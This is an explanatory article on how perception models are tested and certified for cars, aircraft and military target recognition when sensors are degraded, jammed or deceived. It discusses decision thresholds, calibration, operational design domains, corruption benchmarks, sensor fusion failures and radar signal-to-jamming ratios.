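# Certifying perception models for use with degraded sensors, jamming and decoys

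## What a perception model does and what it means to certify one

A perception model is a trained computer model that detects, classifies or locates objects from sensor data. Its output might be "person, 40 metres ahead". Carmakers use perception models to find pedestrians and other vehicles, aviation companies are developing them to guide landings, and armed forces use them to pick out vehicles, ships and aircraft in radar images, a task called automatic target recognition. Engineers used to design by hand the visual patterns that such software relied on. Since the 2010s they have mostly trained neural networks, which learn the patterns from large sets of labelled examples. This has made the models much more accurate, but it also means that nobody wrote down the rules they follow.

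Certification is a formal decision by a responsible body that the evidence justifies a stated use under stated conditions. The conditions are what make certification difficult for a perception model that works near people. Rain, dirt and damage weaken the sensors, and objects appear that were not in the training data. In war and security work, someone may also jam the sensors or set out decoys, which are physical objects made to pass for something else.

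### From a sensor reading to a reported object

When a car approaches a person crossing the road, its camera produces an image as a grid of numbers, which a neural network passes through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers, called the backbone, turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to patterns such as edges, outlines and limbs. The last layers, called heads, turn the features into candidate boxes. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design from 2022, in which one head marks the likely centres of pedestrians, another gives their height in the image, and another corrects the position slightly. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector that handles several kinds of object also gives each box a class label.

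This first list contains many boxes for the same person. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. The software then drops every box whose score is below a fixed decision threshold. Each remaining box is reported as a line such as "person, score 0.83, these four corners". The distance comes from the camera's geometry or a second sensor, and the braking software acts on the result.

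Testers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. Because the boxes don't match exactly, testers measure their overlap with intersection over union, which is the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A value above 0.5 usually counts as a match. Suppose the true box around a person is 100 pixels wide, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels to the side. The ratio is 80/120, or 0.67, so the person counts as found. At 50 pixels to the side, the ratio falls to 50/150, or 0.33. The test then records both a miss (a real object that the detector did not report) and a false alarm (a report of an object that is absent or of another class), although a car acting on that box would probably have braked. Duplicate boxes on one person also count as false alarms. The counts in a test report therefore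 depend on the matching rule as well as the detector.

### Threshold, recall, precision and calibration

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The table shows how both change with the threshold, using invented counts for a set of images containing 100 people.

| Threshold | People found | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
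|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 70% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 20 | 85% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 140 | 95% | 40% |

A lower threshold finds more people but also causes more false alarms. It cannot find a person if the network produced no box for them.

Poor light makes the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms much worse. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) took an unmodified existing detector, YOLOv8x, and required it to miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image on average. On BDD100K, a large public set of driving images, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night when it used the threshold set on clear days. Lower thresholds, fitted to the night images, brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On DAWN, about a thousand real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow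 and sand, separate thresholds for each kind of weather produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, while with a single threshold for all four the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. These are early results from a detector trained on general photographs, and one trained on night driving might well produce fewer false alarms. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that the team tried could not reliably pick out fog.

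Many published scores don't show this tradeoff between misses and false alarms. Research on bad weather usually reports average precision, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. But a car runs at one threshold, and the body approving it needs to know the misses and false alarms at that threshold.

The scores also need checking. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of the boxes with a score near 0.8 should contain the object. If only 700 of 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9 are right, the model is overconfident. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites earlier research finding that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Correcting the scores does not by itself guarantee any particular miss rate.

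One reason is that a missed object has no score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) identifies this as a basic difference between detecting objects and classifying pre-cropped images, where every example gets a score. Calibration metrics for detectors therefore assess only the boxes the detector draws and leave out any people it missed. The detector also attaches no explicit uncertainty to the parts of the image it leaves empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) calls the lack of methods for this a major safety gap in automated driving, where a car relies on the detector being right about empty space whenever it keeps going.

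### What each error costs

For a car, the two errors are far from equal. A false alarm may cost an unnecessary slowdown and a miss can cost a collision, and Taylor and colleagues add that a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving. They turn the difference into a rule. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one miss, so that the total cost is λ times the misses plus the false alarms. Now take a single box with a calibrated probability p of being a real object. Dropping it has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is the cheaper choice when

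p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

A designer who would accept 19 false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box with a probability of at least 0.05. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If only 1% of the boxes the model scores at 0.05 contain a real object, the car will brake for nothing far more often than the designer agreed to.

A single λ is crude even for a car. Feifel and colleagues argue that missing a person in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the vehicle. The most common benchmark selection for pedestrian detectors picks people by their height in pixels and how much of them is visible, so it can leave out that nearby person. Feifel and colleagues also separate false alarms by how much they disturb the driving. A second box on a real pedestrian does little harm, but a "ghost" detection with no person near it can make the car brake in moving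 traffic.

In a weapon or an armed security system, a false alarm is the more harmful error, because the model may report a person or a civilian vehicle as a target. A missed target often means only a lost opportunity, though it can also let an attacker through. Someone who would rather let 99 real targets pass than strike one civilian vehicle has a λ of 1/99, and the same formula then gives a minimum probability of 0.99. Very few test sets are large enough to show that detections scored 0.99 are correct 99 times in 100, especially with damaged or jammed sensors. That proportion also depends on how many civilians are in view for every real target. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on testing for the US Department of the Air Force, warns of cases like this, where a model mislabels an object and the label is then used in a targeting decision.

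So it could be right to approve a model for use in a car and reject the same model, with the same scores, for use in a weapon. The formula makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to set λ and be accountable for it.

### What the sensors measure

A camera measures visible light, mostly reflected, so darkness, glare, fog and a dirty lens degrade its image. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it works at night. However, a person is hard to make out when the surroundings are about as warm as skin and clothing, and thick fog absorbs part of the signal. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances. Fog, spray and snow scatter the pulses, and very dark surfaces reflect little of the light. Radar times the echoes of radio waves, which pass through fog and dust and also reveal an object's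 speed. But the outline is coarse, reflections off metal can create ghost objects, and other transmitters can drown out the echo.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), usually mounted on an aircraft or satellite, combines echoes from many points along the flight path into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, report that it works in nearly all weather and light, which explains its use in military target recognition. They also list many weaknesses: speckle (a grain produced by the imaging method itself), clutter from buildings and vegetation, camouflage, radio interference and deliberate jamming. A small change in the viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, so the same truck produces a different image.

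The classical SAR recognition system, from Lincoln Laboratory in 1993, had stages much like those of the car's detector. A fast first pass discarded regions that plainly held no target. A slower second pass separated real targets from natural clutter, and a last stage identified each target's type. If the first pass discards a region that does hold a target, the later stages cannot recover that target.

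### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does the job people need it to do. Suppose a specification requires a detector to find 95% of standing adults within 40 metres. A detector that finds 97% passes verification. It can still fail validation if it is used on a vehicle that drives past a primary school, where many of the people are small and running.

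The US Air Force has long kept a similar division. According to the National Academies committee, developmental testing checks a system's technical performance against its specification, and operational testing checks whether representative personnel can carry out the mission with it under realistic conditions. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. The committee concluded that this sequence of distinct stages, which had served most weapon systems for 70 years, fails for AI because trained models need retraining and retesting as conditions change.

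The term "validation data set" often causes confusion. In machine learning, it means the data that developers use to tune settings such as the number of layers in a network. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines it this way. A good result on this data is not evidence that the model suits its purpose.

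The certifier then weighs all this evidence for one particular use. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, gives a small example. Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on a way to show compliance for a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. They chose it as a low-risk trial because the pilot always makes the decision. The agreement covers that advisory use and would not apply to a network that flies the aircraft or looks for people on a runway.

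The first difficulty in certifying anything more critical is tracing. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers of the most critical programs must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). An inspector can point to the lines of code that implement a rule such as "sound a warning below 150 metres if the landing gear is up".

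No specific lines of code implement the requirement "report every person within 40 metres". The program that runs the network is general-purpose, and the network's behaviour is determined by its weights, often millions of numbers set by training, which no engineer can read as a rule about people. The requirement therefore can't be traced to code, and the usual measures of test quality fail too. Software testers track structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised, because unexercised code reveals a gap. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, one test case can give 100% coverage.

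Sources disagree about what has gone wrong. Zietsman puts much of the blame on non-determinism, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. That describes chatbots, which choose their words partly at random, better than it describes a detector with fixed weights, which normally returns the same boxes for the same image. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable and that similar inputs get consistent responses. The Pentagon's developmental testing office, DTE&A, warns in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that small changes in the input often produce chaotic changes in the output, and that no underlying theory lets testers fill in the results between the points they have tested. Both descriptions can be true of one detector, which may behave steadily on ordinary images and still fail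 after a slight change that nobody tested. An engineer can infer that a bridge that holds at 10 tonnes and at 20 will hold at 15, but a tester can't infer that a detector that finds a person at 20 metres and at 40 will find one at 30.

EASA proposes to supplement the older method with "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model performs well enough on new data. EASA is still developing this framework, and opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for consultation in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a government report on work that ended in 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

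### The operational design domain

A claim about a detector's performance is incomplete without the conditions it applies to. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as places, light, weather and speeds. A small shuttle bus might have an ODD of paved roads on one campus, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at no more than 30 km/h, or 20 km/h in rain. The speed limit here depends on the weather, and EASA expects an ODD to record such dependencies, along with the range of each condition and how often its values occur. EASA uses "ODD" only for the component that contains the model and "operational domain" for the whole system, because training a model requires more detail than describing the aircraft.

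The ODD determines what the detector has to achieve. Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road must recognise a pedestrian from 22 metres away to brake in time, allowing 0.4 seconds for processing and a few metres of margin. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall took up about 190 pixels of height in their camera images. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres, and the person appears only about half as tall. Raising the speed limit in the ODD therefore makes the detector's task harder, and the old test results no longer cover it.

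A written domain can also omit relevant conditions. EASA calls data an outlier if it falls outside the stated range of some condition, as heavy rain would for the shuttle. A computer can check for that if it can measure the rain. A "novelty" is harder to check for because it satisfies every listed condition, though it would fall outside the domain if the list were more complete. For example, if the shuttle encounters smoke from a burning field on a dry day, in daylight, at 25 km/h, the scene satisfies every condition that the shuttle's designers wrote down.

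### Lost, unfamiliar and false information

Three different troubles can spoil a perception model's output, and they call for different tests.

Sensor data carries less information than normal when mud covers part of a lens, fog thins out the lidar points, or a jammer hides the radar echo in noise. Better training helps up to a point, since a model can learn to recognise a person from half an outline. But the model cannot recover what the sensor never recorded, and beyond that point the only remedies are adding another sensor or slowing the vehicle.

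Information is unfamiliar when the data is clear but differs in kind or appearance from the model's training data. The technical term is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Examples include an overturned lorry and a person in a carnival costume. Even when the image is complete, the model may detect nothing or give a wrong result with a high score. The National Academies committee says deployed models are certain to encounter conditions that their training data did not represent.

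Information is false when someone deliberately causes a sensor to receive a convincing but untrue signal. Spoofing feeds a false signal into a sensor or receiver. A decoy deceives the sensor with a physical object, such as an inflatable tank. An adversarial object has a shape or pattern designed to make a particular kind of model err. EASA gives the example of images projected onto a runway, which could lead a landing assistant to warn the pilot of an object there. A high confidence score does not show that the model is right in such cases, because the deception is designed to produce one.

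Heavy snow hides the edges of a parked car and may also make the whole street look unlike the training images. A tester who sees recall fall in snow has to find out which problem is responsible, because adding snowy training images would fix only the second.

The cause of the trouble matters as much as its kind. Weather isn't timed or placed to make a model fail, so testers can estimate how often fog occurs and calculate a meaningful average miss rate. They do have to allow for fog lasting for hours, which makes misses come in runs, so a thousand frames from one foggy morning provide much less evidence than a thousand from different days. An opponent can choose the conditions in which the model fails. Suppose a detector misses 2% of people, and all of those misses involve one unusual combination of clothing and low sun. The miss rate is 2% for ordinary traffic but close to 100% for an intruder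 who has learned of the combination and waits for the right hour, so the test average doesn't measure the risk from that intruder. Jamming resembles both cases because it removes information much as fog does, but a person decides when to switch it on.

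## Testing with degraded and jammed sensors

Before testing a detector on bad sensor data, a tester needs a list of the ways the data can go bad. A list made from memory tends to begin with rain, fog and darkness, and may leave out faults such as a loose bracket or a scratched lens.

### Which conditions to test

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), a position paper led from the University of York, proposes a way to build the list for a car's camera. It starts from thirty "noise factors" (things that degrade a camera's output) that other engineers had compiled from experience and expert advice. The factors fall into five groups: manufacturing differences between cameras; changes over time, such as an ageing lens; wear and mishaps in use, such as knocks, dirt and scratches; the environment;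 and the rest of the vehicle, which may distort the view through a curved windscreen or supply unsteady power.

The engineers keep the factors that change the brightness and colour of the image's pixels or their position. They give each factor two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be normal (too slight to matter), low (the detector tolerates it) or high (it impairs detection). They also record which factors occur together, because a blow to the vehicle, for instance, tends to shift the camera. They then combine the states within each group into a grid, in which each row is one situation. The six factors for wear and mishaps would give 144 rows, but the dependencies reduce that to 108. The other groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24 rows.

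Each row becomes a condition attached to a safety requirement. In the team's example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the vehicle is 50 metres from the crossing and the conditions of a named row apply. Row 1 of the wear grid describes a camera in perfect order. Row 108 describes one that is displaced, knocked, contaminated, badly obstructed and badly scratched, and no one would expect a detector to pass there. But the rows together should cover everything the vehicle may meet in service, so the intended use must exclude the conditions of any row the detector fails, perhaps through a rule that keeps the vehicle in the depot until someone cleans the lens.

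The expert judgements in the paper are illustrative, and the team ran no experiments. Some of the details would need work before a certifier could rely on them. The paper defines a "high" scratch as one that impairs detection, which assumes the result of the test. A tester would need a physical measure, such as the share of the lens affected. The table has no row for rain, fog or snow, which change the scene more than the camera, so these have to come from the ODD. The method also excludes any factor that only delays or loses frames, on the grounds that it leaves the picture unchanged. That is hard to defend for a moving vehicle. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during one second of frozen video, while the detector keeps reporting a person where they stood when the picture froze.

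The ODD removes conditions from the list as well as adding them. The campus shuttle in the previous section runs only in daylight and in nothing worse than light rain, so its list leaves out darkness but keeps low sun, drops on the lens and vibration from speed bumps. Even so, the five York grids have 252 rows in total if the tester takes one group at a time, and about 80 million combinations if any row of one group can occur with any row of the others. Most benchmarks avoid having to choose among so many combinations by testing one condition at a time.

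### The standard test and its average

Testers usually take labelled clean images, use software to simulate one condition, such as fog, at several strengths, then run the unmodified model on the results and count its errors. The labels remain valid because the simulation doesn't move the objects in the images, so a tester can produce thousands of labelled foggy images without having to collect them in real fog.

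Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern with ImageNet-C, a test for classifiers that give a whole photograph one label. It has 15 corruptions, among them noise, blur, snow, fog and the blockiness of heavy file compression, each at five severities. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)],

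where E(s,c) is the model's error rate at severity s, and A(s,c) is the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same images. Dividing by AlexNet's errors allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. The mean of the 15 values, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error or mCE. ResNet-50, a much stronger network of a few years later, had an mCE of 76.7, which means roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors. Its values for single corruptions ran from 57 for changed brightness to 89 for a frosted-glass blur.

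Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images to measure only the error that the corruption adds. By that measure, the newer networks had hardly improved on AlexNet, so their better results in fog came mainly from being more accurate overall.

An average over severities can hide a detector's failure at the highest ones. Suppose one detector's error rates, from the lightest fog to the thickest, are 5, 6, 8, 30 and 90%, and another's are 24, 26, 28, 30 and 31%. Both average 27.8%, and since the formula uses only the sum, they get the same corruption error. A certifier might accept the first in light and moderate fog if the vehicle stops when the fog thickens, but the second makes too many errors at every level for any weather restriction to make it acceptable.

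The whole curve therefore matters for approval, and its horizontal axis should be in physical units. A driver can estimate a visibility of 80 metres and a weather station can measure it, but neither can do this for "severity 3". The visibility at which misses exceed the agreed limit can then go into the ODD. The tester should also fix the decision threshold before testing, at the value the vehicle will use, because a threshold chosen on clear days can fail badly in other conditions, as Taylor and colleagues found with night images.

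The benchmark's equal weighting of every corruption and severity is also open to question, because Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Equal weights are reasonable for comparing research models, but certifying a shuttle for a valley that fills with fog every autumn would require different weights, which the certifier would have to get from local weather records.

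Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train their models on the test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur didn't help enough with other kinds. So if a developer trains a model on simulated fog and it then passes a test with the same simulated fog, the result is little evidence of how it will perform in other conditions.

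### Benchmarks for detecting objects in three dimensions

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to detectors that use lidar, cameras or both to locate objects in three dimensions. They designed 27 corruptions: four kinds of weather, ten sensor faults, three effects of motion, eight distortions of the objects themselves and two kinds of misalignment between sensors. The sensor faults include lidar pulses that never return from a puddle and interference between the lidars of neighbouring cars. They applied the corruptions, at five severities each, to three public driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C uses only 24 of the corruptions because KITTI lacks the timing and position data that some corruptions require.

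The score is average precision (AP), averaged again over every corruption and severity. A second figure, the relative corruption error, gives the share of clean performance that the model lost:

RCE = (AP on clean data − AP on corrupted data) / AP on clean data.

Dong and colleagues tested 24 models. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, and detectors that combined lidar and camera were more robust. Motion effects, which researchers had rarely tested for before, reduced performance the most in all the models. One such effect is a small error in the car's estimate of its own movement. Software uses this estimate to correct each lidar point for how far the car has travelled during the scan, so an error displaces everything in the scan. Training on artificially varied data, a common remedy, helped only a little. As with ImageNet-C, the models that were most accurate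 on clean data were generally the most robust.

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (September 2026) tests on both KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that the lighter version of its lidar-camera detector reached a mean AP of 63.07% on nuScenes-C, 6.68 percentage points below its clean result. This implies a clean score of 69.75% and a relative corruption error of about 9.6%. The drop was under 3 points for weather and for distorted objects, so some of the remaining faults in the sensors, their motion or their alignment must have lowered the score by more than the 6.68-point average.

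A loss of less than a tenth is small, but it comes from several layers of averaging. AP summarises performance across all decision thresholds, and the benchmark then averages it over severities, corruptions and types of object. The KITTI-C score in the September 2026 paper covers only cars of moderate difficulty. It is a fair basis for comparing research models, but it excludes pedestrians.

### Losing or misaligning one of two sensors

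Combining sensors, known as fusion, helps because lidar measures distance well and a camera shows what an object is. The model can match the two only if both kinds of data arrive and are aligned in space and time. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) sorted the failures into noisy lidar, noisy cameras and poor synchronisation. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) extended this to ten types of corruption, applied them to the nuScenes dataset at several severities, and compared five fusion detectors on the corrupted data.

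If a bump turns the camera by one degree, its view shifts by 0.7 metres at a distance of 40 metres, which is more than the width of most people. A pedestrian's lidar points then fall on the image of the empty pavement beside them. Dong and colleagues simulate this misalignment by adding random errors to the numbers that relate one sensor's position to the other's. They mention that the team behind one large driving dataset had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day. To simulate a delay, they give the model the previous frame from one sensor and the current frame from the other.

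A complete failure is simpler to test because the tester only has to blank one sensor and run the model on the rest. The result can still be unexpected, since a fusion model may have learned to rely heavily on one sensor. Dong and colleagues found that fusion models that coped better with corrupted images tended to cope worse with corrupted lidar. An average over both would hide this trade-off, so a test report should give separate results for each lost sensor. If the vehicle will continue on the camera alone, the camera must meet the full requirement for the speed at which the vehicle continues.

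Multiplying the miss rates of two fused sensors gives their joint miss rate only if the sensors fail independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of people, independent failures would mean that both miss one person in 10,000. But fog, spray and mud affect both sensors at once, so the joint rate can be higher. Measuring how much protection the second sensor gives therefore requires tests that degrade both together. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024), which tests models that draw road maps from sensor data, includes 13 camera-lidar combinations, six of which corrupt both sensors.

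### Several conditions at once

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examines how conditions combine. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while the team varied five conditions (cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction) and how much of the sign objects hid. Three levels of each condition and four degrees of obstruction made 972 scenarios, and a second set with more severe conditions added 1,056.

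The pass mark is more useful than average precision because it depends on what the car has to do. Five existing detectors examined each image, and the average of their scores for the sign had to reach 0.75 before the car was too close to stop. The stopping distance in metres is

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph on dry asphalt it comes to about 26 metres, and the team used 25.55. On a clear day with nothing in the way, the detectors passed easily. The table gives four of the runs in which a parked ambulance partly hid the sign.

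| Conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the score reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain, day | about 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain, night | close to 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog, night | close to 0 | 11–12 m |

The figures only weakly support Vassilev and colleagues' description of the last of these as conditions compounding one another. The ambulance alone had already brought the score to zero at the stopping distance, so bad weather could not lower it further and only delayed recognition by another metre or two. To find out whether rain and an obstruction are worse together than their separate effects would suggest, a tester needs an obstruction slight enough for the detectors to pass in clear weather, and rain light enough for them to pass with an open view.

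In other, more informative runs, a sign with altered contrast, texture and colour scored about 0.40 at the stopping distance on a clear day and about 0.02 in thick fog with a low sun. Testing an ordinary sign in the same fog would show how much of that drop was due to the fog alone.

The test was also too easy in the rain. The team's own formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres for a car at 30 mph on wet asphalt, but the test used the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres throughout. A detector that only just passed in simulated rain would have recognised the sign about 25 metres too late on a real wet road.

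The team then drove a real car past a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, the average score was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and the five detectors agreed almost perfectly because none had found the sign. At 10 mph, they recognised it from about 28 metres, but at 10 metres the score fell from 0.85 to 0.15 before recovering. The 10 mph run would have passed a test that sampled the score only at 20 metres. Two runs are too few to estimate how often either failure happens, but they are a good reason to record the whole approach instead of single images.

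### Simulated fog, fog chambers and real fog

CARLA's weather is simplified, as Vassilev and colleagues say, and its cameras produce sharp images even at speeds that would blur a real camera's. Its fog density is a percentage with no obvious equivalent in metres of visibility. To simulate rain, snow and fog, Dong and colleagues use physical models of laser scattering for the lidar and image filters for the camera. A tester who combines the two methods should check that both represent the same visibility, or the model will be tested in fog that never occurs.

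A fog chamber exposes real sensors to real water droplets. The operator can set the visibility and record the same scene with and without fog, so any difference in the results is due to the fog. However, a chamber only has room for a short stretch of road and a few staged scenes, without the traffic, spray or long views of an actual street.

Recorded weather has all of those. The best-known fog dataset, Seeing Through Fog (also called DENSE), combines the two approaches. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes it as about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, with fog visibility between 20 and 100 metres, plus 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. That visibility range is useful for setting speed limits. Where visibility is 20 metres, even a very well-trained camera-based detector can't be relied on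 to find a pedestrian at 22 metres, the distance Feifel and colleagues calculated for 30 km/h on a slippery road, so the vehicle has to go slower.

The cause of an error is harder to identify in recorded data. Dong and colleagues point out that the bad-weather datasets were recorded in different cities, with different vehicles and sensors, than the large datasets used to train models. If recall falls by 20 points on a foggy dataset from another country, some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar streets. The labels are also less certain than in a simulator or a chamber, where the tester knows each person's position. Annotators work from the same foggy data as the detector, so a pedestrian that both fail to detect is not counted as a miss.

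### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

If performance in artificial fog predicted performance in real fog, much of the driving would be unnecessary. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image with a category such as road, person or car. They scored many models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images, on two test sets. The first was Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, and the second was ACDC, a set of photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness in similar places. They calculated how closely the two scores agreed across models.

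The measure is the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they show no linear relation. The square of r is the share of variation in the real scores that the synthetic scores account for.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
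| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the averages that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones, and that researchers don't need to collect photographs of bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same comparison and argument. Dong and colleagues likewise report that their detectors' results in synthetic weather were consistent with those in real weather. But Agnihotri and colleagues add that the agreement fails for some conditions. These include fog and darkness, which are among the conditions a certifier most needs to know about, and for them the synthetic score is very little help in predicting the real one.

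Oddly, synthetic frost, made by laying a picture of ice crystals over the image, also predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Some models may be more robust than others in general, and almost any disturbance would reveal which ones. If so, the synthetic tests measure general robustness, and their resemblance to particular weather matters less than their names suggest.

Even a perfect correlation between synthetic and real scores would not show that a model performs well enough to approve. Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60 in synthetic fog, and 50, 40 and 30 in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, and the synthetic scores correctly identify the best model. But a certifier who approved that model because it scored 80 would be approving a model that scores 50 in real fog. The scores in this study are also averages over all kinds of pixel, so they could agree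 well overall even if the results for people did not. The study also measured segmentation, which is a different task from detection.

Synthetic tests are still worth running because they are easy enough to repeat after every change to a model. They can also save a trip to a fog chamber, since there is little reason to take a detector there if it fails in mild synthetic fog. The evidence so far supports using these tests to choose between models and reject weak ones, but a claim such as "misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at 80 metres' visibility" needs testing in real fog.

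### Jamming a radar

In the York table, jamming would come under a yes-or-no entry for malicious attacks or electromagnetic interference. A radar test needs a scale, and the usual one is the signal-to-jamming ratio (SJR), in decibels:

SJR = 10 log₁₀(power of the target's echo / power of the jamming).

At 0 dB the echo and the jamming have equal power. At −10 dB the jamming has ten times the power of the echo, and at −15 dB about 32 times.

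*JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from China's National University of Defense Technology, used this scale to test aircraft recognition. The input is a range profile, a line of numbers showing how strongly each part of an aircraft reflects the radar pulse, from nearest to farthest. Jamming adds peaks to this line. The team used four types of jamming and mixed one to four of them in every sample. Some types bury the echo, while others create false structures, similar to spoofing. Their network first learns to separate the echo from the jamming and then identifies the aircraft. For comparison, the team retrained five existing networks on the same jammed data.

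| | Simulated aircraft | Measured aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Types to tell apart | 12 | 3 |
| Signal-to-jamming ratio | −10 to 0 dB | −15 to −5 dB |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | −10 to 15 dB | −10 to −5 dB |
| Average recall, new network | 93.96% | 96.33% |
| Average recall, best existing network | 86.35% | 95.37% |

The higher figure for measured aircraft doesn't mean that the network works better on real data, because it had three types to choose from instead of twelve. A blind guess would be right a third of the time instead of a twelfth. The network's advantage over the best existing one also shrinks from more than seven points to about one with measured echoes. In both columns, the team generated the jamming by computer and added it to clean profiles, so neither result comes from a radar that was actually being jammed.

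Accuracy in the hard cases is again lower than the averages suggest. On simulated aircraft, it was close to 90% at an SJR of −10 dB, but fell to about 76% when the ordinary radio noise was also ten times as strong as the echo. The network was tested on the same four types of jamming it was trained on, but an opponent can use a new type. Every sample also contained exactly one aircraft, so the test assumes the radar has already detected something and doesn't measure how many aircraft it would miss entirely because of the jamming.

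Accuracy at a given ratio of echo to jamming is also different from accuracy at a given distance, because the ratio changes with distance. A radar pulse weakens on its way to the aircraft and its echo weakens on the way back, so the received echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Jamming from a transmitter on the aircraft travels only one way and falls with the square. The ratio therefore falls with the square of the distance, or by about 6 dB for each doubling. If the ratio is −10 dB at 20 km, it is about −4 dB at 10 km and −16 dB at 40 km, which is lower than any ratio in the simulated test.

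Those distances hold for one aircraft and one jammer. If the jammer had ten times the power, the ratio would not reach −10 dB until the aircraft had come within about 6 km. The strength of the echo also changes as the aircraft turns, and the ratio varies with distance by a different rule when the jammer flies separately from the target. Zhao and colleagues set the ratio directly for each sample and calculate it after the radar's processing has sharpened the echo, so it differs from the ratio at the antenna. Their 90% accuracy can be related to distance only when the radar, the aircraft, the jammer and the geometry are specified, and an approval that reads "90% accurate under jamming" without these details would be almost meaningless.

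### Jammed navigation and data links

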